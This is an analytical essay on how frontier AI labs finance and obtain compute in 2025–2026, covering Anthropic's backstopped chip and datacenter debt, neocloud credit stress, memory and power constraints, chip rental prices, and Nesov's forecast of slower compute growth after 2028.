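The datacenters that house the chips also need financing. Epoch AI found five datacenter projects with a combined $15.2 billion of debt. At each site, a project company borrows money to build the datacenter and rents it to Fluidstack, which provides AI computing capacity. Anthropic then pays Fluidstack.

| Site | Developer | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
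| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

The sites average about $11 million of debt per megawatt, and the chips around three times as much. A developer's main contribution is often a site that already has permits and a large power connection. Anthropic and Fluidstack could prepare all five sites at once by using several developers instead of waiting for one to find 1.4 gigawatts of power.

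This supports Nesov's view that a lab doesn't have to wait for one giant campus. The sites are ordinary by the standards of 2026, but even the smallest can power more chips than the 100,000-H100 clusters that were the largest when he wrote.

Google provides the backstops for the buildings. If Fluidstack defaults at Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The backstop takes effect only when each lease begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. The debt pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI thinks reflects both the risk of delays and the limits of the backstop.

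### Why a small company could borrow so much

Suppose the chip debt has an average interest rate of about 6% and Anthropic's rent repays it in five equal yearly payments. Each payment would be about $8.2 billion, almost as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. By May 2026, annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payment would have been about a sixth of that.

The lenders were betting on this kind of growth, but most did not have to rely on it alone. Anthropic had no long record of stable earnings, so lenders could not know how it would fare in a downturn. Broadcom and Google had such records, and both would gain from selling or deploying more TPUs. Their promises made the loans acceptable to investors who would not have relied on a young AI company.

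Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term. It expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as Anthropic makes its payments and more investors get used to this kind of loan. If that is right, Nesov overestimated how much funding would limit labs.

Anthropic's case is good evidence that a lab can obtain compute worth far more than its current revenue. It shows less clearly how investors viewed the company in late 2025, when it was still small. Epoch AI says only that much of the financing was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so some lenders may have committed after seeing the growth.

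It is also unclear how much debt suppliers can back. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, this would require up to about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share as in the first deal, it would be responsible for roughly $600 billion, though not all at once.

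### The autumn of 2026

Lenders had been growing more confident before Epoch AI published its study in August. In June, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported that the developer Applied Digital had sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% for a datacenter that CoreWeave would lease. The rate on a similar sale in November 2025 was 10%.

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that rents out AI chips and builds mostly with borrowed money. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield rises when the price falls. CoreWeave doesn't pay more on bonds it has already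 sold, but it would have to offer a similar return to sell new ones.

The fall continued in November. The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reported a yield of 18% on one of CoreWeave's bonds. The price of insuring against a default implied a more than 70% chance of one within five years. Such figures usually overstate the chance investors expect, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk, but they show how worried the market was.

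Other neoclouds had trouble too. In a *Barron's* column that Mint republished in November, Adam Levine quotes the head of Nebius, who said some sources of capital were "temporarily closed". Nebius had told investors in September that its planned 5 gigawatts would need about $250 billion, of which it had raised only about a fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. Levine thinks capital and politics have replaced equipment and energy as the main obstacle to AI investment.

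Selling shares also became harder. The Australian neocloud Firmus withdrew its IPO, and SB Energy, a datacenter developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, postponed its own. SB Energy has not completed a datacenter but needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, and OpenAI would provide most of the revenue from those contracts. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reported a poor debut for a South Korean neocloud in October, although analysts thought that CoreWeave and similar companies still had other ways to raise money.

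The hyperscalers could still borrow. Oracle said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but by November it had sold another $10 billion of bonds, along with $10 billion of shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first bond sale since 2017, although its business was still generating more cash than it spent. Levine interprets these sales as a rush to raise money in case it became harder to get.

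Investors distinguished sharply between borrowers. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* carries a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, published on 2 December. It tracks the bonds' spreads, meaning how much more they yield than comparable safe bonds. The table shows how far spreads rose in three months, using the median where a row covers several bonds.

| Borrower | Rise in spread, in percentage points |
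|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl, a datacenter leased to Amazon | 0.61 |
| All datacenter projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

Oracle fared much worse than the other hyperscalers because its debts are far larger than the cash it generates. The two leased datacenters show how much the tenant matters, since a building is worth little to a lender if the tenant may stop paying rent.

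The spreads also leave out changes in the yield on government debt, and when that yield rises, borrowing costs rise for everyone. According to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded about 5.08% in early December, so even a hyperscaler with a small spread had to pay more than that to borrow for ten years.

### Expensive money or no money

CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply when it had a contract with the right customer. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* describes a six-year loan for chips that CoreWeave would run under a contract with Meta. The banks offered the loan at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, while one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds was yielding about 16.7%. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reports that strong demand let the banks cut the margin to about 3 points.

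The two prices differ because buyers of the unsecured bond rely on CoreWeave as a whole for repayment, while the new lenders have a claim on the chips and on payments from Meta. The new lenders had money for AI computing but did not want to lend it against CoreWeave's general promise to pay. CoreWeave plans to avoid more unsecured borrowing at these yields through 2027 and expects the Meta loan to cover more than 90% of the related spending.

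A higher interest rate raises the yearly payments on chips proportionally less than those on buildings, because chip debt is repaid quickly and building debt may last much longer. If $1 billion is repaid in five equal yearly payments, each payment is $237 million at 6% interest and $316 million at 17.5%, so nearly tripling the rate raises the payment by a third. Over 15 years, a rise from 7.75% to 17.5% increases the yearly payment on $1 billion by two-thirds, from $115 million to $192 million.

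A lab with rapidly growing revenue might accept such an increase, but a neocloud often can't, especially if it has already agreed a price with its customers. It may then cancel a project that would have been profitable at the old interest rate. For a lab waiting for those chips, the effect is much the same as if the neocloud had been unable to borrow.

There can also be a true shortage of money, in which lenders refuse to lend more at any interest rate. Goldman Sachs thinks credit markets may be approaching this point. It counted $687 billion of AI-related debt sales from the start of 2026 to 3 November. Five hyperscalers accounted for $296 billion, although the bank had earlier predicted $250 billion for the whole year. (Reuters counts just over $500 billion of AI-related debt by early December, presumably because it uses a narrower definition.)

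Investment funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. If a fund may put at most 2% of its money into Oracle's bonds, it can't buy more once it reaches that limit, even if Oracle offers a higher interest rate. Oracle then has to find other buyers and probably pay them more. The market as a whole runs short of money to lend only when too few funds still have room under their limits, but each large bond sale uses up some of that room.

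The hyperscalers do not seem to have reached their borrowing limit. Borrowers announced more than $67 billion of new AI-related deals between 29 October and 3 November, and the spreads of the four strongest companies hardly moved. Their borrowing costs rose slightly over the autumn, while Oracle's rose more. The neoclouds suffered most, and some could not raise money on terms they would accept.

Anthropic did not seem short of money either. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available in its IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, even though technology shares were falling that week. According to the prospectus, customer demand consistently exceeded the compute Anthropic had. With so much cash and too few chips, Anthropic was probably waiting for chips to be delivered rather than for funding. This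 supports Epoch AI's conclusion more strongly than the loans do.

Shareholders can make many times their original investment if AI succeeds, whereas lenders receive only the agreed interest, however well the borrower does. Lenders therefore worry more about the chance of failure, which helps explain why investors were eager for Anthropic's shares while others were selling CoreWeave's bonds. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin from January, had already noted that share prices were far higher than debt prices implied.

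Labs can still suffer when their suppliers run short of money. Anthropic can cancel its $45 billion agreement with the British neocloud Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. Anthropic would then avoid paying for chips that never arrive, but it would still have to find the compute elsewhere. Cipher, one of the developers in Epoch AI's case, agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site for Anthropic. It then raised $850 million in convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares, while CoreWeave's debt was falling.

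OpenAI is more exposed, because both CoreWeave and SB Energy depend on it for much of their future business. CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 8% on the day in December when reports emerged that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Poor sales at a lab can therefore raise its suppliers' borrowing costs just when the lab is least able to pay for the chips itself.

The full effect on construction may not appear until 2027, because CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale all raised large sums in August and September, before conditions worsened. CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion on capex in the third quarter, nearly half its total for the first nine months of the year. It can keep building for a while with money it has already raised.

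### Depending on a few suppliers

Backstops spread the cost of computing among many lenders but concentrate much of the risk in a few suppliers. If Broadcom's credit weakened, lenders would charge more interest on Anthropic's future deals, even if Anthropic's own business were doing well. Investors have already noticed Broadcom's exposure. Its bonds had a median spread of 1.23 percentage points in early December, the highest of the five chip makers Reuters examined.

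Broadcom would probably have to pay at a bad time. If demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic could not pay its rent, Broadcom would also be selling fewer chips and the used TPUs would fetch less, with each problem making the others worse. According to an article on the business-advice site Mondaq, AI chips are poor security for a loan in any case, because they become outdated quickly and their resale value is uncertain. The article suggests that lenders demand shorter loans and lend less against each chip.

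Google is even more closely involved, since it backs the rent at five of Anthropic's sites, supplies the lab's chips and owns part of it. Nvidia has a similar position elsewhere in the industry. It agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and has backed CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Firmus and SB Energy. A fall in Nvidia's profits could make it harder for all of these companies to raise money, even though they may look like separate sources of compute.

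A lab also gives up some independence when a supplier guarantees its debts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of potential conflicts of interest with Broadcom, which is both its supplier and its lessor. A lab that wanted to switch to another company's chips might no longer get the guarantee that made its loans cheap.

Anthropic may need less of this help in future. It now publishes its accounts, and the money from its IPO gives lenders more reason to trust it to pay its rent. If investors buy a larger share of its next chip financing without a guarantee, Broadcom's credit will matter less. Labs that have not made a profit or sold shares to the public will find it harder to borrow without such help.

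## What money cannot buy quickly

Even with cash from its IPO, Anthropic has to wait for factories to make its chips and for developers to build and power the datacenters. Some analysts dispute Nesov's claim that funding is the constraint. They argue that physical supply is the limit, and that money only helps a lab get supplied before other buyers.

### Lead times

Lead time is the time between deciding to add compute and being able to use it. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that lead times get longer as labs grow, because larger purchases depend on things that take longer to build. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but hundreds of thousands usually require a new datacenter. If labs want tens of millions, chipmakers have to build new factories (fabs).

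| What the lab waits for | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A datacenter | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large datacenter or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| New equipment in an existing fab | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new fab for the most advanced chips | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

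The fab estimates combine several delays. The machines that make advanced chips come mostly from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work. A new US fab has typically taken about two and a half years to build, and permits can add several more years.

From the first row to the last, the investment grows ten-thousandfold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI expects an increase of eight months and says four is plausible.

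Epoch AI also expects investors to raise their spending in steps, because they don't know what a thousand times as much compute would earn. They would rather pay for ten times as much, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

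Delays add up when an investor waits for the result of each expansion before ordering the next. If three successive tenfold increases have lead times of one, two and three years, an investor who orders everything at the start waits three years, but one who waits for each result needs at least six. At the time, OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2x a year, which would bring it to a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

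### What has changed since 2025

Labs' spending has not slowed down, although Epoch AI expected it to. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists November 2026 estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, that is about a ninetyfold increase in roughly three years.

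The first row of the table is also out of date. In 2025, cloud companies typically let customers reserve hundreds or perhaps a few thousand chips at short notice. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in the spring of 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a datacenter in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. It would pay Elon Musk's company up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic avoided the one or two years it usually takes to build such a site.

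The estimates for datacenters have proved more accurate. The largest AI site that Epoch AI knew of in 2025 drew about 300 megawatts. In 2026, Epoch AI listed a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power, the computing power of 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion. It has seven times the computing power that Colossus 1 had when it opened in September 2024. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since then. Builders reached gigawatt scale about as fast as the optimistic end of the 2025 estimate, though Meta expects its larger Hyperion site to take four or five years.

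Investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. The lenders behind Anthropic's chips pay out in stages, but Anthropic signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute before its suppliers had delivered most of the earlier orders. Anthropic's revenue was rising so fast that investors could judge demand before the next datacenter opened. This removes much of the delay in the three-step example, but investors have also committed more money to something that might not pay off.

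The last row is still untested. A fab approved when the essay came out would not open until about 2029 or 2030.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because datacenters need time to install new chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6x over the previous year. If the stock grows at that rate throughout 2026, it will end the year at around 50 million H100-equivalents.

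According to Epoch AI, the amount of new capacity added each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023, as customers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5x a year. Some signs suggest that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted in 2025 is therefore not clearly visible for the industry as a whole either.

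Some of the growth comes from better chip designs, which don't require more fabs. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is at least as much computing power as all the H100s made in 2024 by Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that number at 1 to 2 million in its 2025 essay.

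The capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, by 4.6x in a year. An agent repeatedly rereads a long record of its work, so a chip's memory speed often limits it more than the chip's arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, has been growing by 4.1x a year, compared with 3.4x for computing power. If this continues, labs will be able to add AI researchers faster than compute for experiments, which would make that compute scarcer relative to research labour even while the stock of chips grows quickly.

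### Chips and memory

TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers. In a later step called advanced packaging, a factory mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data can move between them quickly. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity is enough to delay the finished chip.

Memory appears to be the tightest of these in late 2026. According to a May headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports that only a few large companies make memory and that AI projects such as OpenAI's Stargate have reserved much of their output for the next few years. Sam Altman put the rise in memory prices at "like 5x, 7x, something like that", as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists*.

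The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports that the memory maker Micron has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027. Its managers would not say when they expect supply to catch up with demand. Coherent, which makes the optical parts that connect chips across a datacenter, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some customers are reserving parts for 2028. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, also says demand exceeds supply.

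UNIAN's *Оперативна пам’ять має бути в дата-центрах, а не в домашніх ПК*, a Ukrainian news report, says the memory shortage should last until 2030. It doesn't explain the forecast, but the date would fit if new memory factories take about four to five years to build, as Epoch AI says new fabs do. The shortage counts against Levine's view that capital and politics have replaced equipment as the main obstacle.

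AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Memory makers already give priority to datacenter orders, which are more profitable. But as AI chips take up more of the world's memory, less remains to bid away from other buyers, and further growth then has to come from new factories.

### Altman's warning to chipmakers

Some of the apparent shortage may come from suppliers counting the same customers twice. Altman raised this possibility at a Semafor event on 16 November 2026. AI shares were falling at the time, and Nvidia had lost almost 29% of its value in a month (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*).

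格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese report, gives Altman's explanation at length. For a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, which could ask labs like OpenAI how many they expected to need. Now there are several, and many of them expect to sell most of their chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, and buy parts on that basis. Altman said OpenAI could not buy everything they made and did not need to, because its demand and its datacenter space were both limited.

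Suppose OpenAI wants a million chips and three companies each expect to supply all of them. Each company reserves memory, packaging and optical parts for a million chips, so the makers of those parts prepare for three million. The parts seem far scarcer than they are until two of the chip companies fail to win the order and cut their purchases.

This is a reason to be careful about using order books as evidence of a shortage, although chipmakers can't withdraw from a signed contract with Micron as easily as they can change a forecast. Altman also stood to gain, because suppliers worried about losing OpenAI's orders may offer it better prices. But at the same event he said revenue and demand were growing strongly enough for the industry to be fine, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*.

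His comment about datacenter space is more relevant to what limits labs. If chipmakers do expand enough to fill the same orders several times over, OpenAI could run out of datacenter space before it runs out of chips to buy.

### Power, permits and local opposition

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast reaching "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI would have to add about 10 gigawatts in two years, about as much as all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026.

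Connecting a large datacenter to the grid often requires new power lines and transformers, or a new power plant. In October, Hindustan Times reported, citing datacenter executives, that utility regulators were refusing to connect some projects unless they supplied their own power. A developer can immediately agree to pay for a plant, but large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of two to three years assumed that AI companies could speed up construction.

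Many communities don't want the datacenters. More than 1,000 across the US tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions in 2026. The research company RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked, and called its count conservative. Even Stargate, which the US president supports, has had planning permission blocked or rejected.

Congress decides few of these cases. Local councils control most land use, and state regulators oversee most utilities, so who wins those offices may affect construction more directly than who controls Congress after the 2026 midterms. A developer can offer a town more tax revenue or pay for better power lines, but it still has to go through the hearings.

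Analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the pipeline of planned US datacenters credible. Developers can propose several sites for the same customer, or announce projects before they have any customer, so many of the proposals could fail without reducing the compute available to labs. The other 65% therefore doesn't measure how far compute will fall short of what labs need.

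Delays at projects with real customers matter more. TeraWulf and Cipher, two of the developers building datacenters for Anthropic, extended their delivery schedules slightly, partly because Anthropic and Fluidstack had changed the design. Nscale had 25,000 advanced chips running in August, about a twentieth of the number it plans. Some of these delays have financial as well as physical causes, since lenders are reluctant to fund a project that is waiting for power.

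### Why one lab can grow faster than the industry

A lab that has 2% of the world's AI chips could in principle get ten times as many by outbidding other users, without anyone making more chips, because it would still need only 20% of the total. But if five such labs tried this at once, they would need every AI chip in the world.

A simple example shows the effect on prices. Suppose every AI chip is for rent and in use, and no new ones arrive. The labs' budgets rise twelvefold, while the total spending of all other users stays the same, so those users rent fewer chips as the price rises.

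| Labs whose budgets rise twelvefold | Rental price | Chips each lab can rent |
|---|---|---|
| One lab with 2% of the chips | 1.2x | 9.8x |
| Five labs with 2% each | 2.1x | 5.7x |
| Two labs with 10% each | 3.2x | 3.8x |

Nesov suggests that ten times the compute might need ten times the funding, which is nearly right for the single small lab. For the two large labs, ten times the funding buys less than four times the compute, and most of the extra money goes to the chips' owners.

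OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to the last row. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute, and the two companies together 15–20%. The five best-resourced developers, which also include xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest served smaller AI companies and other work, such as Instagram's recommendation systems.

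Labs have grown by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power rose about 4x in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of that stock and grew 4x a year while the stock tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years. If the stock instead grew at its more recent rate of 2.6x a year, they would need all of it in less than four years. Their growth would have to slow to the industry's pace well before then, unless the industry sped up.

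Bidding is harder than it looks in the example, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and use some of it in their own products. To rent that compute to a lab, Google would have to value the rent more than a better search engine or advertising system. But other users may give up chips more readily than in the example, and the price would then rise less.

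### The course of rental prices

Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, as we would expect if labs were gaining funding faster than the industry could add chips. According to Epoch AI, hourly rents had risen about 30% from the start of the year by May. In April the newsletter FutureParty reported that rents for Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest at the time, had nearly doubled. This larger figure is less reliable, but the two could both be right if customers competed hardest for the newest chips.

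Anthropic's agreement with Musk's company gives some idea of what a large lab was willing to pay for computing. If the $15 billion a year were only for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The actual price must be lower because Anthropic is also getting part of Colossus 2. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Labs also rationed their compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million weekly developers. Both companies were raising enormous sums, but neither could add chips fast enough to avoid these measures.

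Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for AI output at current prices was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4x, but it called the estimates highly uncertain. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and the amount the world's newer Nvidia chips could produce at 500 million to 20 billion, so the two ranges overlap. The later estimate of 4.6x for agents suggests that the supply for agents has grown somewhat faster than Epoch AI expected, but still less than half as fast as its estimate of demand.

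Evans argued in July, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, that the shortage would pass because companies were spending a trillion dollars or more on new datacenters, models were becoming cheaper to run, and the surge in demand had come mainly from software development. He may be right about the price of existing AI services. Demand from research is harder to meet, because an automated lab would use the chips that customers no longer needed.

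Higher chip rents should eventually increase supply by encouraging companies to build datacenters and chip factories. Datacenters take a year or more to build and factories take several years, so extra funding raises rents before it increases the number of chips. A funding surge that lasted only a year might mostly benefit the companies that already own chips.

### Would many smaller sites help?

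Spreading research over many sites can shorten the wait for power, because the lab can use spare capacity in many places. A site with 5,000 H100s needs 7.5 megawatts, which a local grid may be able to supply without major new equipment. A 1-gigawatt campus needs as much power as 130 such sites and may have to wait for its own power plant.

Smaller sites also reduce the damage that one hostile council can do. If every proposed site had a 35% chance of opening, a lab relying on a single 1-gigawatt campus would have a 65% chance of getting nothing. With ten independent 100-megawatt sites, that chance would fall to about 1%, though the lab would get 350 megawatts on average either way. It would also have to obtain ten sets of permits, and the sites would not be independent if a state banned datacenters or all ten were waiting for the same kind of transformer.

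Spreading processors across small sites does not increase the supply of chips, because a hundred thousand processors need the same memory and packaging whether they go to one campus or twenty sites. Renting chips in existing datacenters avoids the construction delay, but it does not add chips either, so the lab must still outbid other users.

Small sites can still stretch the existing supply of chips a little. When a campus runs out of power, its owner may replace old chips with new ones that do more with the same electricity. If the owner can find a few spare megawatts elsewhere, it can keep the old chips running there, and a lab can use them for small experiments without waiting for new ones.

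## What happens to compute growth when budgets stop rising

Even if builders overcame every physical delay, labs could not multiply their spending every year forever. A few months after his exchange with Ruthenis, Nesov worked out what would happen if AI did not earn enough to keep budgets rising.

### Spending and price-performance

The compute a lab can buy equals its spending multiplied by price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys. If spending triples in a year and price-performance improves 1.5x, compute grows 4.5x. If spending stays flat and price-performance improves by the same amount, compute grows only 1.5x.

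According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5x a year. Since 2023, a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the observed 5x. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

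Some of that spending paid for longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 2.9x, unless labs trained on more chips to compensate.

### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compares the systems that train frontier models. The table converts Nesov's figures into H100s and extends them at the same pace, as he did. The costs are mainly for computing equipment.

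| Year | Training system | Computing power in H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (the chip before the H100) | 7,200 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 15 million | $140 billion |
| 2030 | if the trend continues | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grew about 3.55x a year. Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, cost rose 2.35x a year and price-performance improved about 1.4x a year. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible but thought nobody would spend $770 billion on one system unless AI had become much more capable by then.

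If spending stopped rising after 2028, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4x a year. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as powerful as the one from 2022, and another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050.

A single training run costs far less than the system, because it uses the chips for only a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for a current frontier run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. It also warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it doesn't bring in revenue, and that progress would then depend more on algorithms.

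### Replies to the forecast

Several readers thought compute would keep growing faster than Nesov calculated. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make datacenters 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three years, because it could happen only once. If prices fell before 2029, the saving would make the earlier growth faster and the later slowdown more obvious.

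Another commenter started from the supply of chips instead of money. He estimated growth of 3.4x a year for the next three years, close to Nesov's estimate, by multiplying three factors: 1.35x from better chips, 1.65x from making more of them, and 1.5x from using a larger share of them in one training run. The share can't rise forever, and he expected the other two factors to slow to about 1.2x and 1.3x. That leaves growth of about 1.55x a year, enough for a 2,000-fold increase in 17 years.

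Nesov reached a similar figure by comparing AI with the dot-com bubble. The largest projects of that bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year. If AI spending also roughly tripled over the decades after its peak, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. But he expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

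Another objection is that chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so flat spending on chips could also slow the improvement in price-performance. Nesov answered that the trend had continued for decades without anyone knowing in advance what would sustain it. That is a fair reason to start from 1.4x a year, but the forecast is very sensitive to this rate. At 1.2x a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take almost 42 years.

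AI progress might continue for a while after compute growth slows. One reader expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to learn how to use larger training runs and would still be finding better algorithms with the chips they had. He guessed, with low confidence, that if labs stopped adding both compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

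### Spending in 2026 and Nesov's later estimates

By late 2026, compute budgets were growing about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, faster than Nesov's 2.35x. Epoch AI reported in May that OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

In the same discussion, Nesov guessed that if AI did not get much better, the winning companies' revenue might level off at around $100 billion a year, roughly what today's technology giants earn from products that are mildly useful to everyone. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October 2026 and was still rising. This doesn't refute him, because AI has improved a good deal since he wrote, but it makes it less likely that a lack of money will slow compute growth in 2028.

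The largest sites have not grown as consistently. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is somewhat more powerful than the 2026 system in the table. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028, growth of about 2.2x a year. A single site with 15 million in 2028 looks unlikely because companies would have to start building it now. Labs have put much of their extra money into more sites and into serving customers.

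Nesov had anticipated some of this. He soon came to think that a 2-gigawatt site was more likely in 2028 than the 5 gigawatts that the trend implied. In mid-2026 he made new estimates of the largest models that a leading lab could train and serve. The table gives the lab's total power at the end of the year before each model and the part used for pretraining.

| Model year | Lab's total power | Power for pretraining | Training operations | Parameters |
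|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 10<sup>29</sup> | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1,400 trillion |

He now projects that pretraining compute will grow 3.9x a year up to the 2028 model and 2.2x a year after that. This slowdown is much milder than a fall to 1.4x because he assumes labs will keep adding power until at least 2030. Compute reaches 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, his original figure for a 2028 model, about a year late. He expects the improvement from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds as large as that from 2026 to 2028, partly because labs will run short of training text. The 2031 model would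 have to train on the same data about four times.

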